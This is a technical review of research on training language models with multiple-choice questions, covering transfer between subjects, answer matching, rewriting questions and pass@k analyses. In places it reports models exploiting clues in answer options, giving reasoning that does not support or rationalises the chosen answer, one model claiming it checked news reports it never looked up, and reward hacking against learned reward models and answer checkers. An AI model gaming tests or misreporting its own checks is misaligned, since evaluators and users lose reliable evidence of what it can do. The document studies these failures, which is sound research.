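For multiple-choice training, the best evidence of transfer is from science questions to mathematics, though formatting makes the size of the gain uncertain. Training on MMLU questions, however, made mathematics performance worse. There is little sign that training on multiple-choice science questions improves performance on logic or puzzles. Broad sets of multiple-choice questions seem to work best when mixed with open-ended ones, where they helped in subjects such as law and business with little loss in mathematics.

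For RLVR in general, there is good evidence that training on mathematics helps with code and reasonable evidence that it helps with science. Its effect on medicine ranges from a slight loss to a large gain, depending on the model. In the controlled study, training on code did little for law, medicine or finance. Skills that are rare in pre-training, such as solving unusual logic puzzles, mostly need their own training data.

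None of these experiments trained a model only on medical exam questions and then tested it in law, physics or mathematics, which is the direction of transfer that matters most for the medical studies. AlphaMed would be an obvious candidate, since it could be tested on MATH-500 without further training.

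## Whether the gains survive when the options are removed

Testing on MATH-500 changes the subject as well as the answer format, so researchers who want to know how much a model relies on the options ask it the same questions with and without them. Most have tested finished models, and a few have compared models before and after multiple-choice training.

### What the options give away

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the AlphaMed group) asked Qwen2.5-72B when a resolution against the governor of South Dakota was introduced. Without options, the model wrongly answered 18 February 2021. With six options, it correctly chose 24 February 2022 and wrote that news reports and the legislature's website confirmed the date, although it had not looked anything up.

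The other options were 23 September 2022, three more dates in February 2022, and 24 February 2021. Five of the six dates are in February, five are in 2022, and 24 is the only day of the month that appears twice. Someone who knows nothing about the resolution could find the answer by picking the most common month, year and day. The model may have done something like this, or it may have recognised the correct date among the options.

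The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that normally has no options. Liu and colleagues added five distractors to each question and worked out how much guessing could help. If a model answers a share $A_{\text{open}}$ of the questions unaided and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, it should score

$$A_{\text{open}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{open}}}{k}.$$

The models they tested scored well above this level, both on SimpleQA and on a similar set of questions about images.

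*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) calls the excess over this level "exploitation" and measures it for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. A model that scores 60% without options and 90% with four options has an exploitation of 20 points, because guessing alone would have raised its score to 70%. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options.

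Some of this excess is legitimate. A doctor who can't recall a drug's name may still recognise it in a list, and substituting each option into an equation is a sound way to solve it. Strict grading rules for free text may also reject some correct answers. To locate the advantage more precisely, Raman and colleagues varied what the model saw and when:

| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
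| Options only | Reasons about the options without seeing the question |
| Question and options | Reasons with everything in view, as in an ordinary test |
| Question only | Reasons and answers in its own words |
| Question first, options later | Reasons without the options, then sees them and immediately names a letter |

Given only the options, without the question, Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. Almost every model did better when it saw the question and options together than when the options came later, even after a correction for clues in the options themselves. Solving the problem and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

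Reasoning models exploited the options more than other models did. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes exploitation, because several of the reasoning models had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses.

### How much a model could learn from the options alone

Clues in the options matter more for training if a model can get better at using them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then evaluating it on new items from the same benchmark.

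| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, with neither question nor image | 10% | 51% |

Before this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The rise to 41% is a concern for RLVR, because rewarding the correct letter also rewards learning these patterns. However, the result shows only what a model can learn from the options. A model that also sees the question may make little use of them.

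MMLU-Pro has more distractors than MMLU, but its options reveal more about the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors, and machine-written options may differ recognisably from those in real exams. Any method that adds generated distractors, including the one by Guo and colleagues, may have the same weakness, because a model could learn during training to avoid options in the generator's style. That wouldn't explain the gains they measured on exams written by people, but it might have made those gains smaller.

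### Taking away the correct option

If a model derives the answer to a question, it should reject the options when that answer is missing. Liu and colleagues replaced the correct option in MMLU-Pro and MMMU questions with "None of the above". They then looked at questions that a model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

In many of these cases, the reasoning didn't support the chosen option. One model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was "forest", which was no longer an option, and then chose "home". On MMMU, such mismatches rose from 12–22% of responses, depending on the model, to 47–64%.

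In another example, the reasoning changed too. When egg tempera was an option, a model described a painting's matte finish and delicate colours as typical of that medium. Without that option, the model said the same painting had the texture and detail of oil paint. This is more troubling than a mismatch between reasoning and answer, because a reader would see a consistent argument for the wrong answer.

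Liu and colleagues also report that models often chose the letter that had been correct before the change. They suspect that the models had memorised answer positions, perhaps because the test questions were in their training data. Models chose the old letter 31% to 43% of the time on MMMU, which is not far above chance for questions with about four options. The rates on MMLU-Pro, 29% to 36%, are further above chance because its questions have up to ten options. But the remaining options had moved up to fill the gap, so if they were numbers in ascending order, the one now under the old letter would often be the closest to the correct answer.

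"None of the above" can also act as a clue. When Raman and colleagues included it among options shown without the question, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their reasoning, the models often treated the item as a trick question. The test therefore measures a model's response to an unusual option as well as its knowledge.

### Grading without a letter

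Without options, a program can't grade responses by comparing letters. Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*, in which a second model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging whether a response is correct without a reference.

They tested several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on hard competition mathematics, where a rule can determine which free-form answers are correct. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

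| Way of grading | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the response with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the response with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the response without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In most of the disagreements under multiple choice, the model got the question right only when it could see the options. Recent small models used as matchers agreed with human graders on MMLU-Pro and GPQA nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn to fool the matcher, which would matter if the matcher supplied the reward.

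Answer matching also needs questions that make sense without options, and many don't, such as "Which of the following is true?". Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for this reason, and those that remained were more often about science and mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that 49% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44% of the MMMU questions were usable without options.

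Removing the options matters little for comparing training methods if it lowers every model's score by the same amount. This was nearly the case in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which compared 850 pairs of answers that chatbots gave to a single day's news questions, once with options and once without. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Chandak and colleagues, however, found that several models changed rank on MMLU-Pro and GPQA when the options were removed.

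Options can also lead a model to choose a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of long recordings, compared five models on matched questions with and without options. The models succeeded only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when given options.

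In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built from difficult real patient cases, models instead passed more often without options. Seven models answered six cases in both formats, and the verdict changed in 16 of the 42 comparisons. Ten passed only without options and six only with them. One case about the neck accounted for six of the ten, so the result is weak evidence about which format is harder in general. It does show that a score with options isn't simply an inflated version of the score without them.

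### Rewriting the questions

Liu and colleagues wanted to remove the options from training without discarding half the questions. Their system, ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM"), uses a language model to rewrite each question so that a simple rule can still check most answers. A program first picks out questions with numerical answers, then a language model sorts the rest into three other types.

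| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | How ReVeL checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Find a refrigeration cycle's efficiency and the power it needs, with options such as "4.87, 30.8 kW" | Give the efficiency and the power in kilowatts as two numbers separated by a comma | A rule compares the numbers |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? Five options | The same question without options | A rule accepts "BMW", "BMW AG" or "Bayerische Motoren Werke" |
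| Open answer | "Goya created this work while", with four endings | What professional position did Goya hold when he created this work? | A language model compares the answer with "court painter to the king of Spain" |
| Option by option | Which of five descriptions fits the car's behaviour? | Mark each of the five descriptions true or false | A rule compares the list with "True, False, False, False, False" |

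The last type is for questions that would have several valid answers without their options. Rules could check between 72% and 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark. On 600 sampled responses, this mixed system graded 98.5% correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model grading everything. It also accepted fewer wrong answers.

Rewriting can change what a question tests. The Goya question originally offered exile, military service and study in Rome as alternatives. Asking about his "professional position" rules out some of these and gives away part of the answer.

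### Training with and without options

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems, and then trained fresh copies of the original models on the rewritten questions. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks: MMMU, MMLU-Pro, the physics and chemistry parts of the science test EMMA, and MME-RealWorld, which uses everyday images.

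| Training questions | 3B, tests with options | 3B, rewritten tests | 7B, tests with options | 7B, rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple-choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Multiple-choice, plus ViRL's own open-ended questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten, plus ViRL's own open-ended questions | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

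Training on multiple-choice questions raised the larger model's score by 4.1 points on tests with answer options but lowered it by 3.8 points on tests rewritten as open-ended questions. Training on questions rewritten this way improved both scores. The paper's headline gain of about six points on open-ended questions is measured against the untrained models. Compared with the models trained on multiple-choice questions, the gain is 8.3 points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger.

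On tests with options, training without options raised the larger model's score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 for multiple-choice training. It raised the smaller model's score slightly more than multiple-choice training did. Most of the gain on these tests therefore doesn't require practice with options, which is evidence against the view that multiple-choice training teaches little except test-taking tricks.

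A second collection, Mixed-R1, gave similar results. After training on its rewritten questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% on the tests with options and 32.4% on the rewritten tests.

### How much of the gain is practice with the format

ReVeL produced both the training questions and the tests, so a model trained on its questions had practised the tests' answer formats. This matters most on EMMA, where half of the rewritten questions are lists of true-or-false statements. Each list has exactly one true statement, because the original question had one correct option.

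Untrained models often miss that only one statement in each list is true. Among the lists each model got wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B marked more than one statement true in 63% and GPT-5 in 72%. A model trained on these lists could learn to mark exactly one statement true, which would turn the task back into multiple choice.

A model that marks one of four statements true at random will get the whole list right a quarter of the time. If half the questions take this form, this habit alone would add roughly 12.6 points to its score. The smaller model's score on the rewritten EMMA rose by 12.9 points, from 5.7% to 18.6%, so the habit could explain nearly all of the gain, and the model may have learned little physics or chemistry.

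Training on rewritten questions also beat multiple-choice training on the other three benchmarks, by an average of 5.9 points for the smaller model and 9.7 for the larger, so EMMA doesn't explain the whole result. But true-or-false lists make up 13% to 20% of those tests too, and the models had also practised giving numbers and keywords in the required form.

Multiple-choice training may also have lowered scores partly because the model got used to naming an option, as in the MMLU run of Akter and colleagues. Adding ViRL's own open-ended questions to the training data, without rewriting them, raised the larger model's score on the rewritten tests from 24.7% to 29.5%, slightly above its score before training.

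Liu and colleagues also ran a test without rewriting any questions. They deleted the options from the MMMU and MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense without them. These scores can't be combined with the averages above because the open-ended questions are different.

| Model and test | With options, before → after | Options deleted, before → after | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | 46.6 → 50.9 | 11.8 → 11.6 | 4.5 |
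| 7B, MMMU | 51.6 → 56.4 | 21.4 → 17.1 | 9.1 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5 → 47.4 | 21.1 → 20.4 | 8.6 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 27.0 | 0.8 |

(Accuracy in %, before and after multiple-choice training.)

The gap grew in all four cases, mostly because scores with options rose. Open-ended accuracy fell by less than a point in three cases and by 4.3 points for the larger model on MMMU, or about 17 of roughly 400 questions.

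This is good evidence that the gains didn't carry over to open-ended questions, but weaker evidence that training did any harm. The larger model lost 6.6 points on the rewritten MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.6 when Liu and colleagues just deleted the options. Some of the 6.6-point loss may come from the model failing to follow the rewritten questions' instructions about answer format.

### Medical models trained on the same questions

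The ReVeL models are small and read images, so text-only models might behave differently. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B models on AlphaMed's questions and also tested them on open-ended versions of the four medical exams. One language model wrote these versions, leaving out questions it classified as unsuitable, and another graded the answers.

| Model | With options | Open-ended |
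|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.4 | 43.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on open-ended versions | 36.8 | 25.2 |
| SFT on reasoning about multiple-choice questions | 39.6 | 48.0 |
| AlphaMed, 7B version | 40.5 | 9.5 |

(Accuracy in % with a plain prompt. The two columns cover different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are fair.)

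Here, reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions raised open-ended accuracy by 3 points. The 26-point gain with options probably owes much to better formatting.

AlphaMed started from the same model and learned from the same questions, also with a reward for the correct option, but its result was very different. The two models scored almost the same with options, but without them AlphaMed scored 37 points lower, a gap that the scores with options did not reveal. Something other than the type of reward must be responsible, such as the training prompt or the length of training.

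AlphaMed still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. A prompt asking it to reason first raised its open-ended score from 9.5% to 24.5%, recovering less than half of the drop from the untrained model's score.

The model trained on open-ended questions did surprisingly badly on open-ended tests. Only 1% of its answers matched the reference word for word, compared with 8% before training. The run may have gone wrong, or the model may need the prompt it was trained with. Until someone repeats it, this run is poor evidence against training without options.

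Other evidence on transfer in text is limited. In Guo and colleagues' short-answer test, PubMedQA, the model still chooses between "yes", "no" and "maybe".

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, though it uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers turned 11,842 exam questions into four matched forms: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended. They then took the questions a model could answer in at least one form and measured what share it could answer in all four. Training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores and left this share largely unchanged, while training on several forms increased it.

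### Shortcuts in questions about video

Researchers can run a further check on video questions by removing the video and keeping the question and options. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, did this before and after training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 57,000 multiple-choice questions about short clips. They used SFT, so their results show what a model can learn from this kind of data, but not how reinforcement learning on the same data would change it.

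They first removed every question that the untrained model answered correctly three times in a row without the video, and filtered the test questions the same way.

| Test | With video, before → after | Without video, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the training kind | 49.1 → 89.6 | 19.3 → 49.8 |
| Perception Test, with other videos and questions | 61.1 → 61.1 | 21.3 → 38.3 |

On Perception Test, accuracy without the video rose by 17.0 points while accuracy with it stayed level. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a text-based shortcut that partly replaced its use of the video. Shuffling the options in every pass through the data made almost no difference, so the shortcut must depend on the wording of the options, not their position.

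Part of the 17-point rise may come from the filtering. Removing questions that the untrained model got right without the video leaves those it tends to get wrong, which pushes its score below chance. Chance is about 32% on a recent version of Perception Test. If chance is similar here, a model that guessed at random would score about 10 points higher than the untrained model. The 49.8% on questions of the kind used in training is harder to explain this way.

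Perception Test was also one of the less favourable cases. SFT raised accuracy with the video on four of five other benchmarks, by 1.8 to 11.8 points, and lowered it by 1.5 points on the fifth. Accuracy without the video rose on all five.

Shin and colleagues then tried to block the shortcut during training. They recorded the model's internal activity while it read questions without the video and found the main directions of that activity. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, each weight update $\Delta W$ becomes

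$$\Delta W\,(I - UU^{\top}),$$

which removes any part of the update that would change how the model responds along them. Accuracy on the training kind of question was nearly the same as with ordinary SFT, at 89.2%. On Perception Test it rose to 64.3%, and accuracy without the video rose by only 4.9 points. The shortcut therefore wasn't necessary for the gain. The method needs no reward or reasoning text, so researchers could try it with reinforcement learning too.

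Another way to limit the influence of options is to show them late. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) did this with three agents that search a video over many steps. Each agent first gathered evidence and answered without options. The researchers then restored a saved state from halfway through the run or from its end, and revealed the options.

When the three agents saw the options only at the last step, each scored within 3.4 points of its ordinary multiple-choice result on all six benchmarks. The options therefore helped mainly with the final choice and had little effect on the search for evidence.

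Open-ended scores can also depend heavily on how the answers are graded. On the EgoSchema benchmark, an agent called Gaia scored 81.0% when it saw the options from the start and 80.8% when it saw them at the end. Its free-form answers scored 18.2% or 24.2%, depending on the judge. When another model matched those same answers to the closest option, the score was 72.8%. Much of the apparent gap between formats came from how strictly the judges compared the wording.

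An agent that sees the options only at the last step can still use clues in them to choose an answer. Piercy and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash without any video. It kept about half of its multiple-choice accuracy on average, and 29% of its advantage over chance.

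## Converting tasks into and out of multiple-choice form

Trainers can remove the options from exam questions, which makes the answers harder to guess but also harder to check. They can also add options to tasks that never had them, such as requests for a story or an email, so that a program can check the answer, although this makes guessing easier.

### What developers do with exam questions

In 2025, the developers of two large Chinese reasoning models chose not to train on multiple-choice questions in their original form. Guo and colleagues cite both as examples of the view that the format itself harms training. Moonshot AI excluded such questions when it trained Kimi k1.5. ByteDance converted them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing and assess reasoning better (*Seed1.5-Thinking*, 2025). The conversion was probably easier for ByteDance than it would be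 for the developer of a medical model, because over 80% of ByteDance's science and mathematics problems were mathematics, where the answer is usually a number or an expression.

Some developers also filter questions by how easy they are to guess. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) follows Kimi k1.5 in removing any problem that small models solve in at least one of eight tries without reasoning first. Random guessing among four options has about a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, so this filter discards most four-option questions that the small models know nothing about, even if a larger model could learn from them.

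Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite finance exam questions as open-ended ones to train a version of Qwen2.5-32B already trained on financial texts and worked solutions. One exam item can yield several new questions, because each option can become the subject of its own question. For example, a question about which of four expenses a company can deduct from its taxable profit could become separate questions about how tax law treats each expense. Using the distractors this way partly answers Guo and colleagues' objection that conversion discards the exam writers' carefully chosen wrong answers.

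An answer key only identifies the correct option, so it may not contain the answer to a question built around a wrong option. Pang and colleagues kept a new question only if it contained a single clear request, had a solution that was easy to check, and included all the necessary context. About 32,000 questions passed.

Reinforcement learning on the converted questions raised the model's average over six finance tests and MATH-500 from 76.7% to 85.0%. Pang and colleagues did not train a model on the original questions for comparison, so it is unclear how much the conversion contributed. The conversion did not stop models from relying on the answer options during tests. In one example, a model that had skipped the two earlier training stages discussed every option in detail before picking one.

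### Checking answers that have no letter

Roughly half of the multiple-choice questions that Chandak et al. and Liu et al. examined made no sense without their options, so removing the options limits which questions a trainer can use. The remaining questions need a checker that recognises a correct answer even when it is worded differently.

ByteDance first used a language model that compared each answer with the reference answer and replied yes or no. It sometimes judged equivalent answers, such as $2^{19}$ and 524288, inconsistently, so ByteDance trained a second checker that reasons before deciding. On 456 cases chosen because they were difficult for the first checker, the second was 99.3% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the first. Both were over 98% accurate on ordinary training examples. ByteDance considers the reasoning checker harder to exploit, but it needs much more computation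 than comparing two letters.

A checker can also be fairly small. Su and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge responses that a model produced during reinforcement learning, then trained a 7-billion-parameter checker on 160,000 of these judgments. They compared this checker with a rule that looks for the reference answer's exact text in the response. The table shows accuracy on exam questions from many subjects, with the answer options removed.

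| Training questions | Exact-text rule | 7-billion-parameter checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More training helped when a model checked the answers and hurt when a rule did. One possible reason is that the rule rejects correct paraphrases but accepts lists of answers that include the right one. Longer training gives the model more time to learn habits such as listing several answers.

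The checker's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final tests, and a model trained with the checker could have learned to write answers that this grader tends to mark correct. However, the grader agreed closely with GPT-4o. Su and colleagues removed the options from the whole collection, probably including questions that depended on them, which may be another reason for the low scores. Qwen2.5-72B itself scored only 22.6%.

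Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the checker altogether. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model write its reasoning $c$ for a question $q$, then puts the reference answer $a^*$ in place of the model's own answer. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer at that point:

$$R(c) = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, c).$$

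If only one wording counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward that an exact-match rule would give if the model answered many times after the same reasoning. Suppose one chain of thought on the urinary-infection question leaves the model 60% likely to write "nitrofurantoin", and another leaves it 10% likely. VeriFree gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.1. An ordinary reward is 1 or 0 for each, so the worse chain sometimes scores higher by chance.

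Training then makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely after each chain, in proportion to that chain's reward, so a chain that leads to a different answer does little to teach the model the right one.

Zhou and colleagues trained models without answer options, on about 61,000 questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. The Qwen3-8B base model went from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.9% when a model-based checker supplied the reward. The two methods were about equal with smaller Qwen3 models. Training without options can therefore improve scores on a multiple-choice test, although formatting may account for some of the gain.

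The short answers matter because VeriFree compares the model's answers with a single reference wording. A correct explanation that is long can be worded in thousands of ways, and the model may give a very low probability to the wording in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that accepting several equivalent answers to mathematics problems improved results slightly.

The same reward could work with option letters. If a model's reasoning left it undecided among four options, every response would receive a reward of about 0.25, so picking the right letter by luck would no longer raise it. Luck would still affect the reward if the reasoning itself named a guess.

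### Adding options to tasks that had none

*CasePlay* trains a second model to turn medical case reports into multiple-choice questions, rewarding it for suitable difficulty and quality. This works because a case report contains facts that can serve as the correct answer. A request for a poem has no correct answer, but people can often say which of two poems is better.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, use such preferences to create multiple-choice questions. (This is not the group behind *MED-RLVR*.) Their method, VMR-RLVR, works as follows:

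1. Take a request and two responses to it from an existing dataset that records which response is better.
2. Label the responses A and B in random order.
3. Have the model reason about them and choose one.
4. Give a reward of 1 if it chooses the better response and 0 otherwise, and update the model with GRPO.
5. In the same training run, have the model write its own responses to other requests, and score these with a learned reward model.

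The training data excludes pairs that the model already judged correctly more than 85% of the time. Step 5 is needed because training only on choices makes the model's responses become much shorter, similar to what happened in the audio run. VMR-RLVR therefore only partly replaces the reward model.

The latest version of the paper compares VMR-RLVR with reinforcement learning that uses only the reward model, based on averages over seven tests of writing, conversation and following instructions.

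| Starting model | Untrained | Reward model alone | VMR-RLVR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
| The same model, with identical requests for both methods | 32.66 | 33.85 | 35.60 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

The 1.75-point gain is a better estimate of what the multiple-choice format adds than the headline 3.29-point gain, because both methods in that comparison used the same requests. Nearly half of the 3.29 points comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses. On the two tests that use rules to check whether responses follow instructions, VMR-RLVR led by only about 1.3 points.

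The paper's first version reported a larger gain, 5.99 points, but this was over the untrained model and on eight tests. On the seven tests that appear in both versions, VMR-RLVR led the reward model alone by 2.6 points in the first version. VMR-RLVR's scores did not change in the later version, and its lead grew mainly because the comparison model's creative-writing score was 4.7 points lower.

### Why learning to choose might improve writing

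A model that practises comparing responses may get better at noticing a request's requirements, such as a length limit or a particular tone. If it reasons before writing, it can apply the same standards to its own plans. Zhang and colleagues call this "reasoning by contrast". They found that the trained model's reasoning contained more distinct steps per 1,000 words, while its responses were about as long as those of the model trained with the reward model alone.

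The small gain for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fits this explanation, because that model doesn't normally reason at length before responding. But it also started with a much higher AlpacaEval score than the other two models, so it may have had less room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the preference data alone could explain the improvement. They trained a model on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. This raised the average only from 32.66 to 33.77. However, the comparison favours VMR-RLVR, because only the VMR-RLVR model also practised writing for a reward model. A fairer test would combine DPO with the same writing practice.

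Another possible explanation is that mixing in any task with a checked answer might limit reward hacking against the learned reward model. On WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, training with the reward model alone lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 1.98 to 1.57, while VMR-RLVR raised it to 3.28. Replacing the paired responses with mathematics problems would show whether the benefit comes from practice in choosing.

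The choice task gives a noisy signal because a random guess is right half the time. Suppose 30 of 100 responses compare the two texts carefully and the other 70 guess. The careful responses choose the preferred text 80% of the time, since people's preferences aren't always predictable. They receive 24 rewards and the guesses receive 35, so 59% of the rewards go to guesses. With four options, guesses would receive about 42%.

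As with exam questions, this noise should mostly slow learning, because careful responses still earn rewards more often than guesses do.

Reliable shortcuts are a bigger risk. Random ordering prevents the model from earning rewards by always choosing A, but not by always choosing the longer or more neatly formatted response. If people usually preferred longer responses, a model could score better than chance by picking the longer one, without understanding the request. The trained model's own responses stayed about the same length, which is mildly reassuring, though a model could use length to choose between responses without writing longer ones itself.

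The quality of the worse response probably matters for the same reason. Guo and colleagues found that two-option training suffered when the wrong option was weak, and a careless or off-topic response would be just as easy to reject. Leaving out pairs the model already judges correctly should remove many of these weak responses.

### Why studies disagree about removing options

Guo and colleagues found that removing the answer options changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.5 points compared with ordinary multiple-choice training. Liu and colleagues found an improvement of 8 to 9 points with ReVeL, their system for rewriting questions. The two results come from different kinds of tests, so they don't necessarily conflict.

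ReVeL's large gains were on rewritten tests, most of which had no options. On tests with options, models trained on rewritten questions scored 0.2 points higher than those trained on multiple-choice questions in one comparison and 1.0 point lower in another. Guo and colleagues found similar results on tests that all offered a fixed set of answers. Akter and colleagues, who tested mostly with options, also saw only a small change.

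The two studies therefore agree that removing options from training questions makes little difference to scores on multiple-choice tests. The benefit for open-ended questions is less certain, because practice with the answer formats may explain part of ReVeL's gain.

This also limits what we can conclude about better distractors from Guo and colleagues' comparison. Their method beat all three ways of removing options on average, but the ranking could differ on questions without options. They could check this by giving their trained models the same medical questions in open-ended form.

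Removing the options means giving up half the training questions, and there is little reason to do that for a model that will mainly take multiple-choice exams. Conversion is more useful for a model that will answer patients or customers in its own words. Its trainer could convert the questions that make sense without options and keep the rest as they are, since adding open-ended questions to multiple-choice training was enough to prevent the drop in performance on rewritten tests in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

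## Whether training adds ability or brings out what the model already had

AlphaMed's pilot models gained up to 15.5 points on MedQA after training on only 1,200 questions, which is hard to explain as learning medicine. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve unseen questions that the original model couldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts, and the gain should depend on an accurate answer key.

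The other hypothesis is that training brings out ability the model already had. If so, the original model should sometimes solve the unseen questions that the trained model solves, and training on a few questions should be enough to produce the gain. A better prompt, or even training with a poor reward, might produce part of it.

For medical facts, the second hypothesis is more plausible at the outset. A letter chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so the answer key to all 10,178 MedQA questions carries at most about 2.5 kilobytes. RLVR also doesn't train the model to reproduce the question text, so the model can learn few new facts this way. It could, however, discover a new method of reasoning by trial and error.

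### How often the original model already succeeds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

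where the fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. A model that is right in 2 of 256 responses has a pass@1 of 0.8% but a pass@128 of 75%.

They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models did better with one response per problem ($k = 1$), but the original models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The table follows one GRPO run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

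| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model kept improving on the training problems but only slightly on new ones, and it solved fewer new problems when given 256 attempts at each. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved.

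Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the correct responses to school word problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They conclude that RLVR makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

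Someone who asks a question only once still benefits a great deal if the chance of a correct answer rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2. Some of the rise in pass@1 again probably comes from better formatting, since the original models were given no worked examples and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text.

### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues object that pass@k counts the original model's lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random gives about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

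Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as Pass@K but counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model trained from it using the *DAPO* recipe, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each chain of thought several times.

The original model caught up again on ordinary pass@k. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model was clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the original model solves most problems within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

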